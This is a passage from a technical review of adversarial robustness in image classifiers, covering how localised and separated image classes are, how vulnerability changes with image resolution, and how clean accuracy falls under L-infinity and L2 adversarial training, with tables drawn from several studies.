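Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how localised real classes are. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary most and least, and wrote its volume as exp(−λd), so a larger λ means a smaller box. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed) and food (Food-30), and pictures made by ten image generators (ResynthDB), all reduced to several sizes.

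| Data set | λ of a class, 32 by 32 | λ of a class, 96 by 96 | λ of the whole data set, 32 by 32 | λ of the whole data set, 96 by 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

The class columns are averages over the classes. For VegSeed, a typical side of the box shrinks from 0.45 at 32 by 32 to 0.05 at 96 by 96. If the images lie in such a box, U is at least exp(λd), and the theorem gives no guarantee until the mean squared error of the perturbation exceeds roughly λ/π. At 32 by 32, that threshold is 0.25, or an RMS change of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey. At 96 by 96, the RMS change would have to be 0.96. The attacks in the paper's experiments typically needed a mean squared error between 10^-6 and 10^-4.

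These estimates settle whether the theorem applies here, but they are poor evidence of how localisation changes with resolution. A box can only have a positive volume if there are more images than dimensions, and VegSeed has only 300 images per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues generated at least 30,000 per class by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. At 96 by 96 there are 27,648 dimensions, almost as many as there are images, which makes the shortest sides of a box come out too short by chance. By a rough calculation for independent Gaussian data, this adds about 0.4 to λ at 96 by 96 and almost nothing at 32 by 32. The true effect could be larger, because altered copies of 300 photographs are far from independent.

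The last two columns of the table matter more for robustness. Most of a class's λ is also present in the data set as a whole, because all photographs are smooth, and smoothness makes every class small without moving any two classes apart.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest L-infinity distance between images with different labels, both within the training set and between the test and training sets. If this distance is at least 2ε, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and withstand perturbations of up to ε by giving each input the label of the nearest image. A perturbation of that size leaves the input within ε of an image of its own class and at least ε from every image of another class.

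| Data set | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Radius in their experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

Half the smallest training distance on CIFAR-10 is 27/255, more than three times the usual radius of 8/255. On Restricted ImageNet it is 23/255, almost six times the usual 4/255, though Yang and colleagues trained their networks for this data set on crops of only 64 by 64 pixels. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images, including three photographs that appear twice in Restricted ImageNet, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent and comes from current training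 methods. They contrast this with the toy problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, where the classes overlap and no classifier can be both accurate and robust.

The minimum distance between images of different classes shows only whether zero robust error is possible at a given radius. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates how much robust error every classifier must have on a given dataset. Two images from different classes conflict if they are at most twice the radius apart, because an attacker can then move both to the same point in between, and whatever label the classifier gives that point is wrong for one of them. The calculation pairs up as many conflicting images as possible, using each image once, and every classifier makes at least one error per pair. With 2,000 images per class and 200 such pairs,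 every classifier has a robust error of at least 200/4,000, or 5%. For two classes, some classifier achieves this limit. The name "optimal transport" comes from an equivalent problem, in which one moves the images of one class onto those of the other with as few moves longer than twice the radius as possible.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied this to 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, where the two classes are cats and horses. In L-infinity, the minimum error on CIFAR-10 stayed at zero up to a radius of about 0.2, or 51/255. In L2, the gap between the minimum and the error of adversarially trained networks widened with the radius, most of all on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging beyond an L2 radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. By the transport calculation, however, the attacker needs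 a much larger L2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two to reduce every classifier to guessing. Training failed at the smallest radius on the data set whose classes are furthest apart, so the failure can't be due to the classes being too close together.

The pairing argument is harder with more than two classes, because an attacker can sometimes move three images from different classes to the same point, where at most one of them can be classified correctly. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) records such conflicts in a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two images. Finding the exact solution takes too much computation in practice, so the paper also derives upper and lower bounds that require less.

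### What a finite sample can show

For a benchmark, these measurements nearly answer whether the data allow robustness, because a benchmark like RobustBench scores a classifier on a fixed set of test images. The distances show that a perfect score at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is possible. Yang and colleagues came close by also training networks on the test images. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy at 0.031 against the attack they used.

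The distances are much weaker evidence about images outside the sample, because the smallest distance between classes can fall but not rise as images are added. Bhagoji and colleagues found no conflicts up to 0.2 among 4,000 images of two classes, while the distances that Yang and colleagues measured among all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images rule out conflicts only up to 0.106. Nobody knows how small the smallest distance would be with unlimited data.

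Yang and colleagues also ran a control experiment that weakens the argument. They gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the distances again. The smallest distance within the training set fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still four times the radius of 0.031. By the same theorem, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists even for random labels. They stress that the true labels give a larger distance, but most of the separation comes from the images being far apart whatever their labels, as a few tens of thousands of points in 3,072 dimensions will be. L-infinity distance exaggerates this, because a large difference in a single value is enough to put two images far apart.

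The L-infinity distances do not show whether the data allow robustness at the usual L2 radius of 0.5. Two images whose largest difference is 0.212 must have an L2 distance of at least 0.212, which guarantees a radius of only 0.106. The true L2 distances are probably much larger, and the L2 training runs that Bhagoji and colleagues completed at radii up to 1.5 suggest that robustness at 0.5 is possible for at least one pair of classes.

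A robust classifier can also exist but be impossible to find. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which the sign of one input value always matches the label. A learning algorithm can achieve perfect clean accuracy with this rule, but the rule isn't robust. A perfectly robust classifier also exists, but the construction uses every possible way of assigning two labels to the corners of a (d − 1)-dimensional cube, and a learner can't infer an arbitrary assignment without seeing a large share of the 2^(d−1) corners. Real images are surely more regular than this, but the example shows that the existence of a robust classifier doesn't guarantee that more careful training will find it. Yang and colleagues saw a gap of this sort with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy was about 49 percentage points lower on test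 images than on training images.

### When the best classifier depends on the norm

If classes overlap, some trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can be unavoidable, and Bhagoji and colleagues worked out a case in which it exists for L-infinity but not for L2. Their two classes follow Gaussian distributions with opposite means. If the spread is the same in every direction, the best classifier on clean data is also the best against an L2 attack of any radius. Against an L-infinity attack of radius ε, the best classifier reduces the magnitude of each feature's mean by ε and ignores features whose mean is smaller than ε in magnitude, because the attacker can erase the difference between the classes in those features.

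Suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and a hundred weak features have means of 0.2, all with a standard deviation of 1. The L2 radius in the table harms the ordinary classifier as much as the L-infinity radius does.

| Attack | Features in the best classifier | Its clean accuracy | Its robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 99.8% | |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.2 | Strong feature only | 97.7% | 96.4% |
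| L2, r = 1.56 | All | 99.8% | 89.8% |

The ordinary classifier has a robust accuracy of 89.8% under either attack. In L-infinity, a two-point drop in clean accuracy allows a gain of almost seven points in robust accuracy. In L2 no such trade-off is available, so clean accuracy does not fall and robust accuracy stays lower than in L-infinity. A smaller loss of clean accuracy therefore does not always mean that a norm is easier to defend against. This result depends on the spread being equal in all directions, which is far from true of photographs. With unequal spread, an L2 trade-off appears as well.

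### Perturbations that change what a person sees

All these calculations assume that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball. Distances between images in a data set can't confirm this, because a perturbation may produce an image that belongs to another class but isn't in the data set. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that led human labellers to assign a different class, while models that were provably robust to changes of that size kept their original answer. A robustness test counts the unchanged answer as correct, although it no longer matches the image.

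Tramèr and colleagues show that defending against ordinary adversarial examples makes models worse on these images. They trace the problem to features in standard data sets that predict the label but are too robust, so a model can rely on them and ignore changes that matter to people. If a radius is large enough to include such changes, full robust accuracy is the wrong goal, and the clean accuracy lost in training for it is little evidence of how hard the images are to recognise.

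Measuring people's accuracy on attacked images would test a radius directly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) includes a human evaluation alongside its study of how robust accuracy grows with scale. If people also misread an image after the attack, the error is stronger evidence that the radius is too large than that the classifier is flawed.

### Class regions with too many dimensions

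If the data do allow robustness at the customary radii, we still need to explain why networks lack it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute this to the shape of the region that a network assigns to each class, defined as all inputs, natural or not, that the network places in the class with more than 90% confidence. They sample this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient towards the class until the confidence passes 90%.

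They measure the dimension of a set of images by its participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are now the variances of the images along their principal directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

It equals d if the images vary equally in every direction and 1 if they vary in only one. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, the class regions had about 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072, while the natural images of a class had about 10. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the regions had over 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, while the natural images had about 20. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similar results. Its region for a string of random letters was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

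A region with almost as many dimensions as the cube passes close to nearly every image, so a short step from any photograph should reach it. If so, more robust networks should have class regions with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found the same trend on ImageNet. Class regions in the most robust CIFAR-10 networks still had about 250 dimensions. In one network with 71% robust accuracy at 8/255, the deer, dog and horse regions had between 80 and 140 dimensions, and samples from them were recognisable as animals. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, every region had at least 1,397 dimensions and all the samples looked like noise.

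This account attributes adversarial vulnerability to the dimension of class regions, which adversarial training evidently reduces, even though nobody designed it to. The concentration theorems start instead from the number of values in an image, which training can't change.

It is less clear that high dimension causes the vulnerability. Random noise has a participation ratio close to d. If a short step from any noise image reaches the class region, the resulting samples are still mostly noise, so their dimension must be near 3,072. A high dimension and a short distance to the region are then partly the same observation. Theoretical support is also loose, because a simplified model explains the direction of the effect but not most of its size. The model treats the class region as an ellipsoid, and raising the region's dimension to 3,072 reduces its squared L2 distance from a random point from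 about 500 to about 50. This leaves a distance of about 7, which is 14 times the customary L2 radius for CIFAR-10.

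## Experiments that change resolution and keep the picture the same

Several groups have trained or tested networks on the same pictures at different resolutions, and their main results disagree. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that as resolution rises, adversarial examples become easier to construct, whereas Singh and colleagues found that robust accuracy can improve. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in how the groups trained their networks and measured the attacks.

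### Growth with √d before training

The theoretical case that larger images make networks more vulnerable starts from how networks are initialised. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain it with a single neuron, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d, where x₁ to x_d are the image's values. The usual initialisation draws the weights at random with mean 0 and variance 1/d. If the average squared input is 1, the output is a sum of d terms with variance 1/d each, so its variance is 1 at every image size. Without such a rule, signals would fade or explode as they pass through a deep network.

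A weight with variance 1/d has a typical size of 1/√d, so the d changes in an L-infinity attack of radius ε add up to about

ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d

For Gaussian weights, an attack of size ε moves the output by 0.80·ε√d. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.44 on a 32-by-32 image and 3.5 on a 256-by-256 one, although a typical output has size 1 in both cases. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and move the output by only about 0.01 at either resolution. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that vulnerability would grow in proportion to d rather than √d, because they held the typical weight fixed as the image grew.

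The theorem extends this to deep networks built from convolutional or fully connected layers with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Before training, the Lq norm of the loss gradient grows as

d^(1/q − 1/2)

For an L-infinity attack (q = 1) this is √d, and for an L2 attack (q = 2) it is constant. If the L2 radius grows with √d, the damage does too.

The proof writes the gradient for one image value as a sum over all paths through the network from that value to the output. Each path whose ReLUs are all active contributes the product of its weights. Products from different paths are uncorrelated, so the average squared gradient is the sum of the average squared products. A neuron with n inputs has weights of variance 2/n, and its ReLU is active half the time, so it contributes a factor of 1/n. The product of these factors along a path is the probability that a random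 walk from the output back to the image takes that path. The walk has to end at some image value, so the probabilities of all the paths add up to 1. If the network's connections treat all image values alike, the average squared gradient for each of the d image values is 1/d, and a typical gradient entry has size 1/√d regardless of the number of layers.

The theorem assumes random, independent weights, so it strictly holds only before training. It also doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNet-50, in which some connections skip layers. Smaller initial weights would remove the growth, but the signal would then shrink toward zero in a deep network and training would fail.

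### CIFAR-10 enlarged by copying pixels

To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. They trained a separate convolutional network for each size and each strength of adversarial training. They gave all the networks the same number of parameters and spread out the convolutions on larger images so that each still covered the same part of the picture.

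With normal training, the L1 norm of the gradient on test images grew linearly with √d, so the networks became more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks. This growth weakened as adversarial training got stronger, and eventually disappeared. At a given L-infinity training radius, clean accuracy was practically the same at all four sizes. The trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability was also the same across sizes, except among lightly defended networks, where vulnerability reached higher levels with larger images.

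This fits the copying argument, which implies that the best attainable trade-off at a fixed L-infinity radius is the same at every size. In the experiment, adversarial training also found about equally good classifiers at each size, while normal training did not. So when images are enlarged by copying pixels, the same L-infinity radius lowers clean accuracy by the same amount at every resolution.

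These experiments all used very small radii. The test attack could change each value by 0.08% of the pixel range, or about 0.2/255, which is a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit file and a fortieth of the customary 8/255. Clean accuracy started to fall at a training radius of about 0.0005 in normalised units, or roughly 0.03/255. That is surprisingly small, given that clean accuracy fell by only 7.9 points at 8/255 in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. The results are therefore good evidence about gradients but weaker evidence about the radii in common use.

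As training went on, the gradients on training images shrank and stopped depending on image size even without adversarial training, while those on test images grew and kept their √d dependence. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the gradients they started with. If so, normal training makes a network less sensitive to the extra directions, but only near the training images.

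They also plotted the L1 norm of the gradient against its L2 norm at each size. The points again lay close to a line, but the slope did not simply scale with √d. Multiplying an exchange rate measured on small images by the ratio of side lengths therefore doesn't give the rate for large images.

### Photographs with real detail

Copied pixels are artificial, so the same researchers also built a data set of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes. They started with photographs of 256 by 256 pixels and reduced them to smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way as before, but adversarial training now gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability at full size than at the smaller sizes.

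Adversarial training therefore did better than the minimum that the averaging argument guarantees, so the networks must have used detail in the large photographs that was both informative and hard to attack. It is less certain that this would still be true at 4/255, because fine detail often has low contrast, and an attack of 0.2/255 may leave it intact where one twenty times as large would not.

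### Enlarged digits and grey borders

In the paper with the concentration theorem for images, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits from 28 pixels per side to 56 and 112 by copying pixels. Without adversarial training, networks for the larger digits were far more vulnerable at the same L2 radius. This increase wouldn't be expected from the gradients at initialisation, whose L2 norm doesn't depend on image size. The network design may be partly responsible, because they adapted only the fully connected layer to the larger images, so each convolution covered a smaller part of the digit.

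With adversarial training, however, the L2 radius that the networks withstood doubled when the images grew from 28 to 56 pixels wide, and doubled again from 56 to 112, as the √d rule predicts. Robust accuracy also fell suddenly once the radius passed a threshold, and Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these networks were close to the limit for any classifier. The doubling alone doesn't establish that, because it would also occur if the networks withstood only half the possible radius at every size.

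Putting a border around a picture also adds pixels without adding information. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, surrounded MNIST digits with uniform grey. A border three pixels wide raises the number of values per image from 784 to 1,156 and leaves the distance between any two images unchanged. As the border widened, the L2 perturbation needed to lower the accuracy of normally trained networks shrank at first and then levelled off. The networks also became less robust to L-infinity attacks on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

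A classifier that ignores the border is exactly as accurate as one for the original digits, and exactly as robust in either norm. The decline must therefore come from what the networks learned to do with the border, not from the data.

Haldar and colleagues explain it by the gap between the ambient dimension, the number of values in an image, and the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the images vary. CIFAR-10 has an ambient dimension of 3,072, while three estimation methods put its intrinsic dimension between 9 and 32. Their theorem concerns two-layer ReLU networks that classify clusters of points. The points in each cluster differ in only a few directions, and in all the others they share a small random offset. An ordinary network learns weights for these offsets because they help to identify the cluster. The weights do no harm on clean data, where the offsets are constant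 within each cluster, but an attacker can change the offsets.

As the gap between the two dimensions grows, the L-infinity radius sufficient for such an attack shrinks towards zero, while the L2 radius levels off. If the total length of the offsets stays fixed, the L-infinity radius falls roughly as 1/√d, apart from a logarithmic factor. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived the same rate from the initial weights, but here the weights are trained.

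Haldar and colleagues also used real photographs. They trained ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side, with 30 runs at each size, and attacked them in L-infinity at radii up to 16/255. The networks were more vulnerable at higher resolutions. The number of values per image grew 25-fold, from 12,288 to 307,200, but the estimated intrinsic dimension barely changed (from 29 to 31 by one method).

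They used only normal training. In their discussion, they suggest that adversarial training closes the gap because it fills the space around each image with training examples in every direction. They did not test this, but it is consistent with the flattened growth on enlarged CIFAR-10 and the doubling radii on enlarged MNIST.

### The same photographs at 64 to 400 pixels

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind in 2026. They reduced the pictures in VegSeed, Food-30 and ResynthDB to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. For each data set and size, they trained four architectures with four methods: normal training, adversarial training, and two methods that clean up the image before classifying it. They trained and tested each of the 192 networks at a single size.

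For each network, they used a gradient attack to look for the smallest perturbation that fooled it on each image it classified correctly without an attack. They then recorded the mean squared error (MSE) that was enough to fool it on 90% of those images. Between 64 and 400 pixels, the MSE needed to fool the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and over 20 on ResynthDB.

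A 400-by-400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64-by-64 one, so an unchanged L2 norm would already reduce the MSE by a factor of 39. All three declines are smaller than that, so at 400 pixels the attacker needed a larger L2 norm than at 64. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30 was the most robust network at every size on that data set:

| Image size | MSE for 90% success | RMS change | L2 norm |
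|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5/255 | 2.0 |
| 128 × 128 | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1/255 | 2.7 |
| 256 × 256 | 0.87 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4/255 | 4.1 |
| 400 × 400 | 0.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9/255 | 5.2 |

The RMS change falls by more than half while the L2 norm rises by a factor of 2.7, so whether the larger photographs are "easier" to attack again depends on the unit.

Not every network became more robust in L2:

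| Data set | Network | Training | Factor by which MSE fell, 64 to 400 | L2 norm at 64 | L2 norm at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30 | MobileNet | Normal | 28 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Food-30 | ResNet-50 | Normal | 8 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Food-30 | ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 6 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | MobileNet | Normal | 92 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| ResynthDB | MobileNet | Adversarial | 342 | 0.93 | 0.32 |

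The L2 radius of the normally trained MobileNet on Food-30 stayed nearly constant as resolution rose, as the √d theorem implies. On ResynthDB, where the classifier must identify the generator that made a picture, robustness fell in both L-infinity and L2, with and without adversarial training. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that vulnerability grows faster when a classifier relies on weak cues. Traces of a generator may well be in the fine texture that only the larger images preserve.

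Unlike the usual kind, their adversarial training also had no fixed radius. The training attack changed each image just enough to change the network's answer. If a network was more fragile at 400 pixels, it also trained on smaller perturbations, so the procedure didn't require it to withstand the same RMS change as the network for 64 pixels.

One of the four architectures keeps the network's input the same size when the size of the photograph changes. Every image goes to a frozen CLIP encoder, which first resizes it to 224 by 224, and only a small classifier on top is trained. With normal training on Food-30, the MSE needed to fool this model still fell by a factor of 6.5 as the images got larger, so a larger network input can't be the cause. A likely reason is that an attacker who changes a 64-pixel image before it is enlarged can produce only smooth patterns at 224 pixels, while starting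 from a larger image allows fine patterns too.

### Whether the images or the classifiers are at fault

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the extra vulnerability comes from high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks. The averaging argument suggests that the networks are the cause. A classifier for 400-pixel photographs could shrink them to 64 pixels by averaging and then apply a robust 64-pixel network. To fool it on Food-30, an attacker would need an RMS change of about 4.5/255, the same as at 64 pixels. On a 400-pixel image, that is an L2 norm of about 12.3, more than twice the 5.2 that was enough to fool the 400-pixel network the researchers trained.

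This is an inference, since they did not build such a classifier. It is also approximate, because 400 is not a multiple of 64 and they shrank their photographs by bilinear interpolation instead of averaging. But these details are unlikely to close such a large gap. At least on Food-30, the larger photographs permit more robustness than training achieved.

The classifier that shrinks its input would lose some clean accuracy. In those experiments, networks for small images usually had lower clean accuracy, and networks for larger images could be more accurate when the perturbation was very small. Some of the lost robustness may therefore come from using detail that makes the classifier more accurate. On ResynthDB, giving up that detail could lower clean accuracy considerably.

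### One network tested at several sizes

Singh and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks at 224 by 224 pixels with an L-infinity radius of 4/255, then tested them at resolutions from 192 to 384 without further training. Every network reached its highest robust accuracy at 256 or 288, a gain of 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points over its robust accuracy at 224.

They tested the large ConvNeXt-B network with a convolutional stem at several radii:

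| L-infinity radius | 192 | 224 (training size) | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

At 4/255, moving from 224 to 256 pixels raised clean accuracy by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.2. At 8/255, moving to 256 pixels gained 0.6 points, but moving to 288 lost 0.6 and moving to 320 lost 2.5.

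Singh and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. Higher resolution improves clean accuracy up to a point, but it also strengthens the attack, and does so faster at larger radii. Subtracting robust accuracy from clean accuracy separates the two effects. At 4/255 the attack lowered accuracy by 19.8 points at 224 pixels and 20.5 at 288, so the higher robust accuracy at 288 came from better clean accuracy rather than better resistance. At 8/255 the drop grew from 45.5 to 47.9 points. That increase was larger than the gain in clean accuracy, so robust accuracy fell.

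The improvement in clean accuracy may have little to do with robustness. Random training crops, enlarged to 224 pixels, tend to show objects larger than they appear in whole test photographs. A somewhat higher test resolution enlarges the test objects and reduces the mismatch.

Robust accuracy improved only marginally for L2 when the radius was scaled with √d. Networks with a convolutional stem stayed very stable even at much higher resolutions. The strength of the attack therefore changed little with image size, at least over this modest range.

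### New networks trained at larger sizes

A network trained at 224 pixels has not adapted to larger images. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) instead adversarially trained ImageNet networks at larger sizes from the start. These networks were more robust at higher resolution, although the paper mentions a general belief that higher resolution weakens robustness by giving the attacker more room. A ResNet-50 trained at 380 pixels reached 36.9% robust accuracy, compared with 33.0% for the standard version. In a ResNet with smooth activation functions in place of ReLU, training at 299 pixels added 1.2 points of clean accuracy and 1.5 points of robust accuracy.

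Some of that gain probably reflects extra computation. A convolutional network does nearly three times as much computation on a 380-pixel image as on a 224-pixel one, and the paper treats resolution as one of several ways to scale up a network. Making the ResNet deeper gave a larger gain of 6.4 points. But if higher resolution made L-infinity robustness much harder to achieve at a fixed radius, the extra computation would have had to outweigh a large loss, and there is no sign of such a loss.

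### Why the headline results conflict

The experiments line up better when we sort them by training method:

| Experiment | Source of the extra pixels | Training | Result at larger sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Copies | Normal | More vulnerable in L-infinity |
| Shafahi and colleagues, MNIST | Copies | Normal | More vulnerable in L2 |
| Haldar and colleagues, MNIST | Grey border | Normal | More vulnerable in both norms |
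| Haldar and colleagues, dogs and churches | Real detail | Normal | More vulnerable in L-infinity |
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Copies | Adversarial | Same trade-off in L-infinity |
| Shafahi and colleagues, MNIST | Copies | Adversarial | L2 radius grows with √d |
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 12 ImageNet classes | Real detail | Adversarial | Better trade-off in L-infinity |
| *Smooth Adversarial Training*, ImageNet | Real detail | Adversarial | Higher robust accuracy |
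| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, Food-30 (ResNet-50) | Real detail | Adversarial, no fixed radius | Less robust by MSE, more robust by L2 norm |
| Singh and colleagues, ImageNet | Real detail | Adversarial, at 224 pixels only | Higher robust accuracy up to 256 or 288 pixels |

Normally trained networks became more vulnerable at larger image sizes in each of the first four rows. Adversarial training at a fixed L-infinity radius removed or reversed this effect. A network learns to disregard useless directions only if training penalises it for using them, and training on clean images does not do this.

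In the two cases where adversarial training at a fixed radius gave better results at larger sizes, the larger images had real detail, which copying pixels can't add. But real detail also brings extra weak cues, which may be why results for ResynthDB were worse at larger sizes.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report attack success rates, while Singh and colleagues report robust accuracy, and the two papers also use different units. An attack success rate leaves out images that the network gets wrong without an attack, whereas robust accuracy counts them as failures. Measured by attack success rate, Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B did not improve between 224 and 288 pixels. The 4/255 attack succeeded on 26.1% of the correctly classified images at 224 pixels and 26.4% at 288, and the 8/255 attack succeeded on 59.9% and 61.6%. A network can therefore have higher robust accuracy at a larger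 image size and still be slightly easier to attack on the images it classifies correctly.

The two results still partly disagree when both are expressed as RMS change. Singh and colleagues' networks kept the same L2 robust accuracy across image sizes when the RMS change was constant, while the ResNet-50 on Food-30 needed less than half the RMS change at 400 pixels that it needed at 64. The range of sizes explains part of this, since it spans a factor of two in the first case (192 to 384 pixels) and more than six in the second. Singh and colleagues also used one set of weights, trained at a fixed radius, for every size, while the Food-30 networks were trained separately for each size, with no training radius to make them comparable.

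Comparisons between different data sets can't isolate the effect of resolution. *SegPAR* (2026) changes only a few pixels to attack networks that label every pixel of an image. It found that adversarial training helped much more on high-resolution street scenes than on a lower-resolution collection of everyday photographs. The paper conjectures that resolution is partly responsible, but the pictures and labels also differ.

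There is reasonable evidence that a fixed L-infinity radius does not become much harder to defend as photographs grow from 224 to 380 pixels. The evidence for L2 is weaker, because Shafahi and colleagues' experiment with digits supports the √d rule only for images enlarged by copying pixels, and Singh and colleagues never trained against L2 attacks. The missing experiment is to train a new network on real photographs at each size, with an L2 radius that grows with √d, and measure how much clean accuracy each network loses.

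## Comparing clean-accuracy costs between L-infinity and L2 training

If two networks share a data set, an image size and an architecture, any difference in how much clean accuracy they lose under L-infinity and L2 training must come from the norm or the choice of radii. Separating these effects requires a way to match L2 radii with L-infinity radii.

### Equal volume on CIFAR-10

Araujo and colleagues gave the L-infinity and L2 balls nearly equal volume, with radii of 0.031 and 0.83 respectively, and trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 in each norm. They also tried mixed training, which uses either the more damaging of the two attacks on each image or one chosen at random. A third defence, noise injection, adds random noise to every image before the network classifies it.

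| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L-infinity attack | Accuracy under L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity | 85% | 43% | 37% |
| L2 | 85% | 37% | 52% |
| Mixed, more damaging attack | 80% | 37% | 50% |
| Mixed, random attack | 80% | 40% | 55% |
| Gaussian noise only | 79% | 23% | 34% |
| Uniform noise only | 87% | 22% | 36% |
| L-infinity plus Gaussian noise | 74% | 35% | 43% |
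| L-infinity plus uniform noise | 80% | 40% | 39% |
| L2 plus Gaussian noise | 79% | 23% | 34% |
| L2 plus uniform noise | 87% | 23% | 37% |

Training in either norm lowered clean accuracy by nine points, but L2 training defended against a somewhat weaker attack. The networks with mixed training give the fairest comparison of the two attacks because they were trained against both, and their accuracy was 13 to 15 points higher under the L2 attack than under the L-infinity attack.

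The last two rows are nearly the same as the noise-only rows, so the adversarial part of the training seems to have had little effect there. This is odd, because L2 training without noise did much better.

### Clean accuracy at many radii

Seeing how clean accuracy falls as the radius grows requires training at several radii under each norm. The best published sweep is in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* by Salman and colleagues (2020). They trained ImageNet networks from scratch at nine L2 radii and five L-infinity radii, all for 90 epochs with a three-step attack. L2 radii up to 0.05 changed the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 by at most 0.2 points. The table gives selected radii for three networks, the last being a ResNet-50 with twice the width.

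| Training radius | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| L2, 0.25 | 67.4% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| L2, 0.5 | 65.5% | 73.2% | 75.1% |
| L2, 1 | 62.3% | 70.4% | 73.4% |
| L2, 3 | 53.1% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| L2, 5 | 45.6% | 56.1% | 60.9% |
| L-infinity, 0.5/255 | 66.1% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| L-infinity, 1/255 | 63.5% | 72.1% | 74.7% |
| L-infinity, 2/255 | 59.6% | 69.1% | 72.4% |
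| L-infinity, 4/255 | 52.5% | 63.9% | 68.4% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 42.1% | 54.5% | 60.8% |

For each L-infinity radius, we can interpolate the L2 radius that gives the same clean accuracy. ResNet-50 has 63.86% clean accuracy at an L-infinity radius of 4/255, which falls between 70.43% at an L2 radius of 1 and 62.83% at an L2 radius of 3. It is 86% of the way from the first to the second, so the matching L2 radius is about 2.73.

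| L-infinity radius (ResNet-50) | Clean-accuracy cost | Equal-cost L2 radius | Ratio of the two radii | Equal-volume radius | Corner distance ε√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 2.1 points | 0.35 | 181 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 1/255 | 3.8 points | 0.70 | 179 | 0.74 | 1.52 |
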